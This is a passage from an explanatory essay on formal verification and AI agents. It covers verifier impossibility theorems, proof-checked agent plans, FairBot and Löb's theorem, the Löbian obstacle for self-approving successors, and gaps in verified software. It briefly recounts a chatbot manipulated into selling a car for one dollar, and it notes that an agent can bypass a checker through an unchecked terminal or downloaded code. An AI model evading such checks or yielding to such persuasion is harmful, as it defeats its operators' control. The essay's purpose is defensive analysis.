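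Another theorem concerns verifiers that check a program's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that behave well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on tests. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in a finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many cases. But a proof from the program's text covers infinitely many cases without inspecting them one by one.

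The paper accepts that one can verify a single, fixed, finite system, at least in principle. It also argues that a supervisor able to verify a general AI would have to be just as general, and would therefore need a supervisor of its own. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out unaided what the AI will do, but not of a proof checker, which can be a small, fixed program even if a far more capable system wrote the proofs.

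### A verifier that people trust

The last of these impossibility results concerns the verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that examines programs and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it is never wrong, except that it may answer "don't know".
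- A is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They proved that no system can have all three. The proof uses a program that takes another program P and a record T of A at work, and does roughly this:

```
goedel(P, T):
    if T is a valid record of A examining P,
       and T ends with "always stops":
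        return an answer different from P(P, T)
    return 0
```

Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove that `goedel` always stops, because it runs P only after A has found that P always stops, and otherwise returns 0 immediately. But A has to answer "don't know" about `goedel`. If A answered that `goedel` always stops, there would be a record T of A reaching that answer, and `goedel(goedel, T)` would have to return a value different from the one it returns.

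Panigrahy and Sharan proved a similar result for a verifier that looks for harmful behaviour, provided that the verifier always stops and does nothing harmful itself. Limiting how long the program being checked can run doesn't avoid the problem. For any limit, there is a program that people who trust the verifier can easily prove won't stop in time, but the verifier has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly that long itself.

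The people have an advantage over A only because they assume A is accurate, which A can't safely assume about itself. If they trust A because it has passed many tests, their proof about `goedel` is only as reliable as those tests. A second system that assumed A was accurate could also solve the problem, but it would have a `goedel` of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An agent's guard can also accept "don't know" as an answer, as long as it treats that answer as a refusal.

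### Asking for a proof with every program

None of these theorems prevents a guard from demanding a proof for each program before running it and refusing any program that arrives without one. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. One of their examples was a network filter that a user wants to load into an operating system's kernel, which is also a common use of eBPF. The eBPF verifier has to find out for itself why a filter is safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies the filter also supplies the proof:

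1. The owner of the computer publishes a specification, such as "the program reads only the memory it has been given".
2. The supplier sends a program and a formal proof that it meets the specification.
3. A proof checker tests whether the proof is correct and is about this program and this specification.
4. The computer runs the program if the proof passes, and refuses it otherwise.

The supplier can be an AI agent that nobody trusts. A false proof fails the check, and if an attacker changes the program in transit, the old proof either fails too or still proves that the changed program is safe. `halt_harm` causes no difficulty, because the computer refuses to run it unless somebody proves that T never stops on I.

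In *Return of the Theorem*, a talk to software engineers, the programming language designer Erik Meijer (2026) proposed treating all agents this way, as "guilty until proven innocent". The agent would write its whole plan as a program in a restricted language instead of acting step by step. A verifier would check the plan against the owner's rules before any of it ran. If the plan failed the check, the agent would write another one, which takes little effort now that AI can generate code.

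Meijer's language, Universalis, reads somewhat like English but has an exact logical meaning. Its checker uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetical conditions. To check a plan, the solver looks for a case in which the plan breaks a rule. The plan passes if the solver proves that no such case exists. Meijer rejects Python for writing plans because importing a Python module can run code that redefines other operations, even addition. To know what 2 + 3 means in a Python plan, one would have to check everything the plan imports.

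### Checking a car dealer's plan

One of Meijer's examples is a chatbot that a customer talked into agreeing to sell a car for one dollar. Suppose a dealer has two models and sets a minimum price for each:

| Model | List price | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Van | $40,000 | $35,000 |

The specification is that whenever a plan calls `sell(model, price)`, the price is at least the minimum for that model. A customer asks for a discount, and the agent writes this plan:

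```
plan(model, offer):
    price = list(model) - list(model) / 10
    if offer >= price:
        sell(model, price)
```

The checker looks for a model and an offer that would break the rule:

1. The plan sells a car only if the offer is at least `price`.
2. `price` is nine tenths of the list price, which is $21,600 for the hatchback and $36,000 for the van.
3. To break the rule, `price` would have to be below $20,000 for the hatchback or below $35,000 for the van.
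4. Neither is the case, so there is no counterexample and the plan may run.

This covers every offer a customer could make. If the agent had written a 15% discount, the checker would have found a counterexample, because the van would cost $34,000. If the customer had persuaded the agent to write `sell(model, offer)` with no condition, an offer of one dollar would have been a counterexample. As with Cedar, the customer's persuasiveness doesn't affect the check.

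Now suppose the agent gets the price from the dealer's own pricing program:

```
plan(model):
    price = quote(model)
    sell(model, price)
```

This plan is safe because `quote` never returns less than the minimum. But the rules given to the checker don't include that fact, so it can't rule out that `quote` might return 1, and it rejects the plan. The dealer could verify `quote` and add the result to the rules. More simply, the agent could put `if price >= minimum(model)` before the sale, and the plan would pass regardless of what `quote` returned.

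A plan for haggling is harder to repair. It starts at the list price and comes down by $500 at a time:

```
plan(model, offer):
    price = list(model)
    while price > offer and price - 500 >= minimum(model):
        price = price - 500
    if offer >= price:
        sell(model, price)
```

This plan is also safe, but a checker for a language without loops, such as Cedar, would reject it immediately. A checker that accepts proofs could allow it if the agent supplied the invariant "`price` is at least the minimum". The list price satisfies the invariant, and the loop subtracts $500 only if the result still satisfies it. The price also serves as a ranking function, since it falls by $500 on every pass and never goes below the minimum, so the plan stops.

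Better tools can reduce the number of safe plans that a checker refuses, but in a Turing-complete language the halting theorem makes some of these refusals unavoidable. Gumbau Mezquita identifies this as the drawback of proof-carrying code, because the agent can't take a safe action if the proof is too complex. How much this matters depends on the agent's work. A sales agent needs only a few kinds of plan, most of them easy to prove, while a coding agent writes all kinds of programs, many of which have no written specification. Meijer's talk gives no figures for how often a checker would refuse a real agent's safe plans.

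### A guarantee for an agent that never stops

Checking plans one at a time can also establish something about the agent as a whole, even if it runs for ever. The surrounding program might look like this:

```
agent():
    repeat for ever:
        plan, proof = model(everything seen so far)
        if check(plan, proof):
            run plan
```

Suppose the dealer wants to limit the agent's total discounts to $50,000. The specification for each plan is "if the total is at most $50,000 before the plan runs, it is at most $50,000 at every moment while the plan runs and afterwards". The total starts at 0. If the checker refuses a plan, the total stays the same, and if it accepts one, the plan's proof guarantees that the total stays within the limit. Staying within the limit is therefore an invariant of the endless loop. The proof of this invariant needs no facts about the model, and it holds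 even though the agent may be Turing-complete.

The argument holds only if every action goes through `check`. If the agent can also open a terminal and type commands, the proof doesn't cover what it does there. Plans must also be unable to run unchecked text as code. Otherwise, an approved plan could download a second program and start it.

The invariant must also be about something that only checked plans can change. If salespeople give discounts from the same budget, the total may rise after the checker approves a plan but before the plan runs. The plan then has to read the current total and reserve its discount in a single step that nobody else can interrupt, and the proof has to assume that the dealer's database carries out that step correctly.

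## Programs that predict each other by proof

The dealer's guard had to examine the agent's plans, but the agent didn't have to predict the guard. Prediction is harder when two programs each base their behaviour on what the other will do. If each simulates the other, neither ever stops, but a proof can sometimes show what they will do.

### A game between two programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, once and without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. They might score as follows, with your points first:

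| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You get one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own points therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a program instead. Each program receives the other's text and returns "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If your opponent submits this program, you get 3 points by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. But if one player's copy contains an extra space,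 both programs defect.

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however its author typed it. The obvious way is to run it:

```
mirror(other):
    return other(mirror)
```

This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when two copies of `mirror` meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. With a step limit, each copy would run out of steps and have to use a default. If the default is "defect", both copies defect, but if it is "cooperate", an opponent can waste steps until the limit and then defect.

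### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that looks for a proof instead of running its opponent:

```
fairbot(other):
    if there is a proof that other(fairbot) is "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The proof has to be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

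The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets itself. The program's text seems to allow both copies to cooperate, or both to defect, each waiting for the other. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, all of whom either guessed wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument. The two copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

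Let □p mean "p has a proof in the system". Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only when it can also prove p. For example, arithmetic can prove "if the Collatz conjecture has a proof, then it is true" only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence s that says "if s has a proof, then p". Gödel had already shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

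1. Suppose s has a proof. The system can then prove □s, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together with s itself, this gives a proof of p. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □s → □p.
2. We assumed that the system proves □p → p. It therefore proves □s → p.
3. This is exactly what s says, so the system has proved s.
4. Since s has a proof, the system proves □s, and with line 2 it proves p.

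### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two people write FairBot separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "`fairbot1` cooperates with `fairbot2`", and let B be "`fairbot2` cooperates with `fairbot1`". Arithmetic can prove the first three lines below from the two programs' texts:

1. `fairbot1` cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
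3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.
5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the two programs' source code to match, so it still works if one has an extra space. Barasz and colleagues showed that it also works when the programs search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

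The argument also doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same five lines with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give examples of designs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and vice versa. They list ten open problems and argue that current game theory is poorly equipped to analyse programs that read each other.

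FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score 4 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof before it cooperates: that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. For the second proof, it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and Gödel showed that arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove that any statement lacks a proof.

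### Limiting the search for a proof

FairBot as written above isn't quite a program, because its search may never end. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Only finitely many texts are that short, so this version always stops, whatever its opponent does. But the search may take a very long time, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ texts of just 100 characters.

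The limit k on proof length leaves the argument for cooperation incomplete, because a proof may exist but be too long. If k is very small, two FairBots find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. The theorem doesn't specify the threshold.

It works because the proof that the programs cooperate grows much more slowly than the limit k, so a larger limit leaves more room for the proof. A single general argument covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down that number, which takes only 333 binary digits when k is 10¹⁰⁰.

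Limited simulation failed because each copy of `mirror` had to repeat all the steps of the other. A limited FairBot needs only a proof of how the other's search will end, and that proof can be far shorter than the search.

Critch's result also covers programs with different limits, as long as both limits are large enough and each program allows longer proofs for longer opponents.

### Making simulation stop

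Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to keep simulation by adding a small chance, e, of cooperating immediately:

```
grounded(other):
    with probability e:
        return "cooperate"
    return other(grounded)
```

When two copies meet, each usually runs the other, but eventually one cooperates without running anything. The copy running it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain. With e = 0.05, the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 levels, counting the first program, which means an average of 19 simulations. About six runs in a thousand need more than 100 levels.

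Oesterheld compares the program to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the repetition happens inside the simulations, and the players play the real game only once.

For this to be an equilibrium, an opponent must not gain by defecting. A program that always defects gets 4 points with probability e and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 3e. This is no more than the 3 points for cooperating as long as e is at most 2/3. With e = 0.05, defecting earns 1.15 points on average.

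The two methods have different weaknesses:

| | FairBot with a limit | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A short enough proof about the opponent | Random numbers and an opponent it can run |
| Does it stop? | Always | With probability 1 against a copy, but not if the opponent itself runs for ever |
| Opponent that always defects | It always defects | It cooperates with probability e |
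| Opponent too complicated for proofs | It defects | It copies what the opponent does |

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prefer simulation to proof mainly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about an opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network, but one can still run it.

Simulation has its own difficulty with three players, since each program has to simulate two others. With e = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth generation contains about 600, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels in advance. Each program removes at least one number from the list before passing it to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer levels left. The programs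 also have to store their results, because otherwise the average running time can be infinite.

With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation can't sustain all of these outcomes.

Simulation can also be wasteful. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Filan points out that a smaller e makes the programs simulate each other for longer without gaining any information. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a compiler could detect that every level copies the next and return "cooperate" without running the chain. That would be analysis, though it would need only a few specific kinds of reasoning and no general search for proofs.

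People don't have to agree on one method beforehand. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and `grounded` cooperate with each other. Let G be "`grounded` cooperates with FairBot":

1. If G has a proof, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does `grounded`, either immediately or by copying FairBot.
3. So □G → G, and by Löb's theorem G has a proof.
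4. FairBot finds a proof of G, so both cooperate.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with `grounded`, because `grounded` sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. The change is to have PrudentBot accept a proof that its opponent defects against that program with high probability, such as 95%.

### Language models as players

People writing programs for these games have usually used neither method. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary, which is a good reason not to expect FairBot to cooperate with everyone. But players who want to cooperate can write programs that are easy to prove things about, and FairBot gives them a reason to.

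Language models can predict what a program will do from its code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models may do better, but predictions of this kind aren't sound, so a program that relied on them would sometimes cooperate with an opponent that defects.

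In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received each other's code. The model could revise its programs over ten rounds, each of which was a repeated game. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the model mostly adapted its programs to what had happened earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat. These results are weak evidence about games played only once, where there is no history to use.

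Glass's experiment is closer to the FairBot problem. The players submit strategies in ordinary English, and a language model reads both and determines whether the first player shares money or keeps it all. One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, "both share" and "both keep the money" both fit its rule, just as with FairBot. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them.

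Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, whoever runs them. Glass acknowledges that the choice in this experiment came from the judge, not the strategy. A different model could consistently choose the other answer, and nothing in Mirror's text would show that it was wrong.

### Approving a successor

A program may also have to predict a program it is about to create. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam, and moves a gate only if it has proved in some formal system T that the move is safe. The agent is about to hand control to an improved version of itself that follows the same rule. The new version is better at finding good moves, so by Vinge's principle the agent can't list those moves in advance. It needs a general proof that whatever its successor does will be safe.

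LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar agents in this way as "tiling itself". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why an agent that relies on proofs has trouble doing so. They named the problem the Löbian obstacle:

1. From the successor's text, the agent can prove that the successor makes a move only if T proves that the move is safe.
2. To conclude that the successor's moves are safe, the agent also needs "if T proves that a move is safe, then it is safe", for every possible move.
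3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for moves that it already proves safe. If T proved it for every move, T would also prove that every move is safe, including opening all the gates at once.

The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate therefore prevents the agent from approving an equally strong successor in this way. People who believe that T is sound could add "whatever T proves about safety is true" to the agent's axioms, creating a stronger system, T₁. The agent could then approve successors that use T, but not successors that use T₁, for the same reason.

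We could repeat the step and start the agent with T₁₀₀. It could then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which could approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. Each generation would have a weaker logic than the last, and the chain would end after a hundred successors.

Another solution is to make every successor submit its moves, with proofs in T, to one fixed checker outside the agent, like the one that checks the dealer's plans. The agent then needs to prove only that its successor can't bypass the checker, not that T is sound. The people who built the system have to assume T's soundness. The disadvantage is that no successor can replace the checker or justify its moves in a stronger logic, even if it finds a better one.

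Researchers have also looked for logics in which an agent can approve equally strong successors for ever. Such a logic has to avoid what Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, it can leave the job to the successor, which can use the same proof to leave it to the next one. If this continues for ever, nobody presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will. A logic that allows all these proofs is therefore unsound.

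Probabilities offer a weaker kind of trust. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would already give it about that probability. But this holds only in the long run, nobody can say how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

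### If real systems don't reason by proof

One can object that none of this matters, because real AI systems don't prove that a change is safe before they make it. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Two decades later, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, described coding agents that edit their own code without first proving that the changes are useful. Earlier projects had selected such agents mainly by their scores on programming tests. The paper reported that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, and proposed a measure based on the descendants instead.

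Löb's theorem doesn't stop such agents, because they never try to prove that their successors are sound. But they also have no guarantee that their changes are safe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of making the system unsafe, the chance of at least one failure in a million changes would be about 63%. Programming tests are far too small to detect such a rare fault.

In the interview, Filan suggests reading the work on FairBot as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are proofs. Oesterheld agrees, and doubts that anyone could prove things about many real programs. On this reading, the results carry over only if something like Löb's theorem also holds for less exact reasoning, and Filan says it may not.

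## Checking what a finished proof covers

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to find out whether the theorem is about the right thing. Several well-known systems have failed in ways that correct proofs about them didn't cover. Anyone who hears that somebody has proved an AI system safe, or the guard around it, should therefore ask four questions:

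- Is the specification what people wanted?
- Does the model in the proof match the program that runs?
- What does the proof take on trust?
- Which inputs, and which parts of the system, does it leave out?

### Is the specification what people wanted?

In WPA2, a security standard for wifi networks, two devices exchange messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic. The attack makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, which resets a counter that should never repeat. The attacker never learns the key, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof, whose specification didn't cover when a device installs a key.

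A specification can also be useless because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The testers gave one tool the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool's translation declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The translated statement therefore has a valid proof, as would any other statement that began with the same assumption.

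Two quick checks catch many such mistakes. One is to find an input that satisfies all the assumptions. The other is to try the specification on a program known to be wrong. For example, "The output is always even" is true of a program that always returns 0, so it can't be the whole specification of `double`.

### Does the model match the program that runs?

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) included a version with a proof that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written a similar version for Java's standard library, reported that both contained the same error. They calculated the middle position like this:

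```
middle = (low + high) / 2
```

If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 1.6 billion, the sum is 3.1 billion, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. It wraps round to −1,194,967,296, so `middle` is −597,483,648, and the program crashes because a list has no negative positions. The proof didn't cover this overflow because it was about integers with no size limit. The error went unnoticed in Java for about nine years because it appears only in lists of more than a billion items.

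The gap can be much wider when an AI system writes the model from a program's code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep its copies on several computers consistent. Claude returned essentially the original paper's description of Raft, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

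Another model in the same account, of a system called ZooKeeper, had a subtler fault. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader and may change their votes. The real program keeps only each server's latest vote, but the model kept every vote it received. If server A votes for B and then for C, the program holds one vote from A and the model holds two. A theorem about elections might therefore be true of the model but false of the program, or the other way round. Nearly all the specifications from the leading AI models tested were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code.

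There are several ways to close the gap between the model and the program. One is to generate the model with a translator that follows the definition of the programming language. Somebody can prove the translator correct once for all programs. Another is to prove that a particular model and program agree. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of the checks that make sure users of a blockchain can pay their fees. The company later proved that the C++ function that performs the checks is equivalent to the model. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, as Cedar's developers do, but such testing doesn't prove that they always agree.

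### What does the proof take on trust?

Proof assistants let people leave a step unproved and come back to it. In Lean they write `sorry` in place of the missing proof, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`, so a reader can find these gaps in seconds. The gaps can be much harder to see in a large project with its own build settings.

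Cryspen, the company that develops the cryptography library libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. In reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three, all in the specification or the proofs. Symbolic Software sells security services and was already in a public quarrel with Cryspen, but it published the relevant lines, so readers can check the arithmetic.

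One error concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. A step called decompression multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of 2 and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the fraction. When the divisor is 2, it should add 1:

| Input | Correct result | Result in the specification |
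|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1) / 2 → 0 | (0 + 1664) / 2 → 832 |
| 1 | (3329 + 1) / 2 → 1665 | (3329 + 1664) / 2 → 2496 |

The number 1,664 belongs in the opposite step, compression, which divides by 3,329, and somebody apparently copied it from there. The program that customers run did the calculation correctly, and only the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that the two agree would have failed and revealed the mistake, but the project's build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it.

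Another of the three was a lemma, or intermediate theorem, stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. These numbers go up to 4,095, and one bit can hold only 0 or 1. By default the build skipped the proofs in that file because they were slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that turned the checks on. Cryspen's status page listed the file as fully verified.

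Even a complete proof depends on the software and hardware beneath the program. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data compression program in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a weekend of attempts to break it. A Claude agent ran the program almost 106 million times on generated inputs, without being told that anyone had verified it. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs.

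To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the error, and no proof about lean-zip could have exposed it, because those proofs assume the runtime works correctly.

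Compilers are another source of errors. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated C programs and found errors in every one. CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, did much better than the others, and its errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time. Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor stops ordinary programs from reading the operating system's memory. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs do this. seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors, although the proof contained no mistake.

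Finally, the reader has to trust the proof checker. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, an error in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past errors that would have let someone prove a false statement. Such errors matter more when an AI system writes the proof, because it may try millions of variations and keep whichever one the checker accepts.

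The usual protection is to check the proof again with an independent program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that an error in one is unlikely to be in another. The article's main example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A June 2026 presentation on Lean's website adds that disagreements between two kernels expose errors that neither would reveal alone. A second kernel doesn't help with a wrong specification, though, because both kernels check the same statement.

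### Which inputs and parts does it leave out?

One of lean-zip's main theorems covers any data smaller than 1 gigabyte. In the notation used above, it amounts to this:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

The theorem has a size limit and, less obviously, covers only files that `compress` has produced. It implies nothing about what `decompress` does with a file an attacker has written by hand. It would also be true of a pair of programs that returned their input unchanged. A single impressive theorem may establish little, though Lean-zip also has other proofs about the compression format.

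The other bug the agent found was in a part of lean-zip that had no theorems. This part reads the size of each compressed file from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program.

Attackers look for the weakest part of a system, so the code around a verified core needs as much attention as the core. Symbolic Software also reported faults in code that Cryspen distributes alongside its verified functions. One was a 32-bit counter that went back to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption method needs a different number for each message, so an attacker who saw two messages with the same number might be able to read them or forge new ones.

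### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published a much larger project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote formal proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The attempt also turned up errors that people had missed for years.

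The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used open-source software around the clock. It relies on fuzz tests, short programs that pass automatically generated data to a library to see whether anything breaks. A fuzz test for a library that reads images might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data):
    image = decode(data)
    release(image)
```

OSS-Fuzz can run such a test billions of times and still cover almost none of the possible data. Claude turned the tests into specifications that cover all of it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the compiled program for each of 239 tests exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, failing an assertion (a check that programmers write into the code) or making a memory-safety error, such as writing outside its allotted memory.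 The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs are about machine instructions, not source code. Claude worked with programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out two advantages of this approach. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about its output. Nobody has to define C, C++ and every other source language exactly either, because one definition of the machine's instructions covers them all.

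Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and the Ukrainian news report РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* both put the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines, while Keles gives a billion. РБК-Україна adds that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. For 239 proofs, that comes to 143 million, which fits the lower figure much better, though a few enormous proofs could make up the difference. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them all, which would take nearly six years for 180 million lines at one line per second without sleep.

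A failed proof can show where a bug is. Suppose a program tracks the free space in a block of memory with a 32-bit count that can't be negative. To prove that the program never writes outside the block, we need the invariant that the count never exceeds the actual free space. If some path through the program subtracts 1 when the count is 0, the count wraps round to 4,294,967,295. The invariant is then false, and the proof fails at that subtraction.

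РБК-Україна reports that Claude found hundreds of hidden errors, and lists several:

- A count that fell below zero could make a decompression program write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of nearly 64 megabytes, and only when it used more than 2 gigabytes of memory.
- One program read outside its memory if it carried out operations on files in a certain order.
- There was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.
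- A logical error made it possible to get round a restriction on loading files.

Claude also corrected errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. The image decoder shows why the proofs were worthwhile, since a fuzz test would have found its error only by generating a huge and very specific input. But a limit on the inputs can hide errors. If this one had needed a 65-megabyte input, the specification would have excluded that input and the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

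According to РБК-Україна, Anthropic cautions that software with such a proof isn't free of errors. The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions that each proof states. So far they cover programs that do one thing at a time, include all the library code they need and run on RISC-V in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and servers have other processors, so the copy of a library that people use is usually a different compiled program from the one proved. An application may also call the library's functions in an order that the fuzz tests don't cover. Keles adds that somebody still has to check the definitions of the processor and of Linux, on which all 239 proofs depend.

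Never crashing is also a modest property to prove. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would pass as long as it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies errors of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. Such errors rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. The Anthropic researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

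### When proofs become cheap

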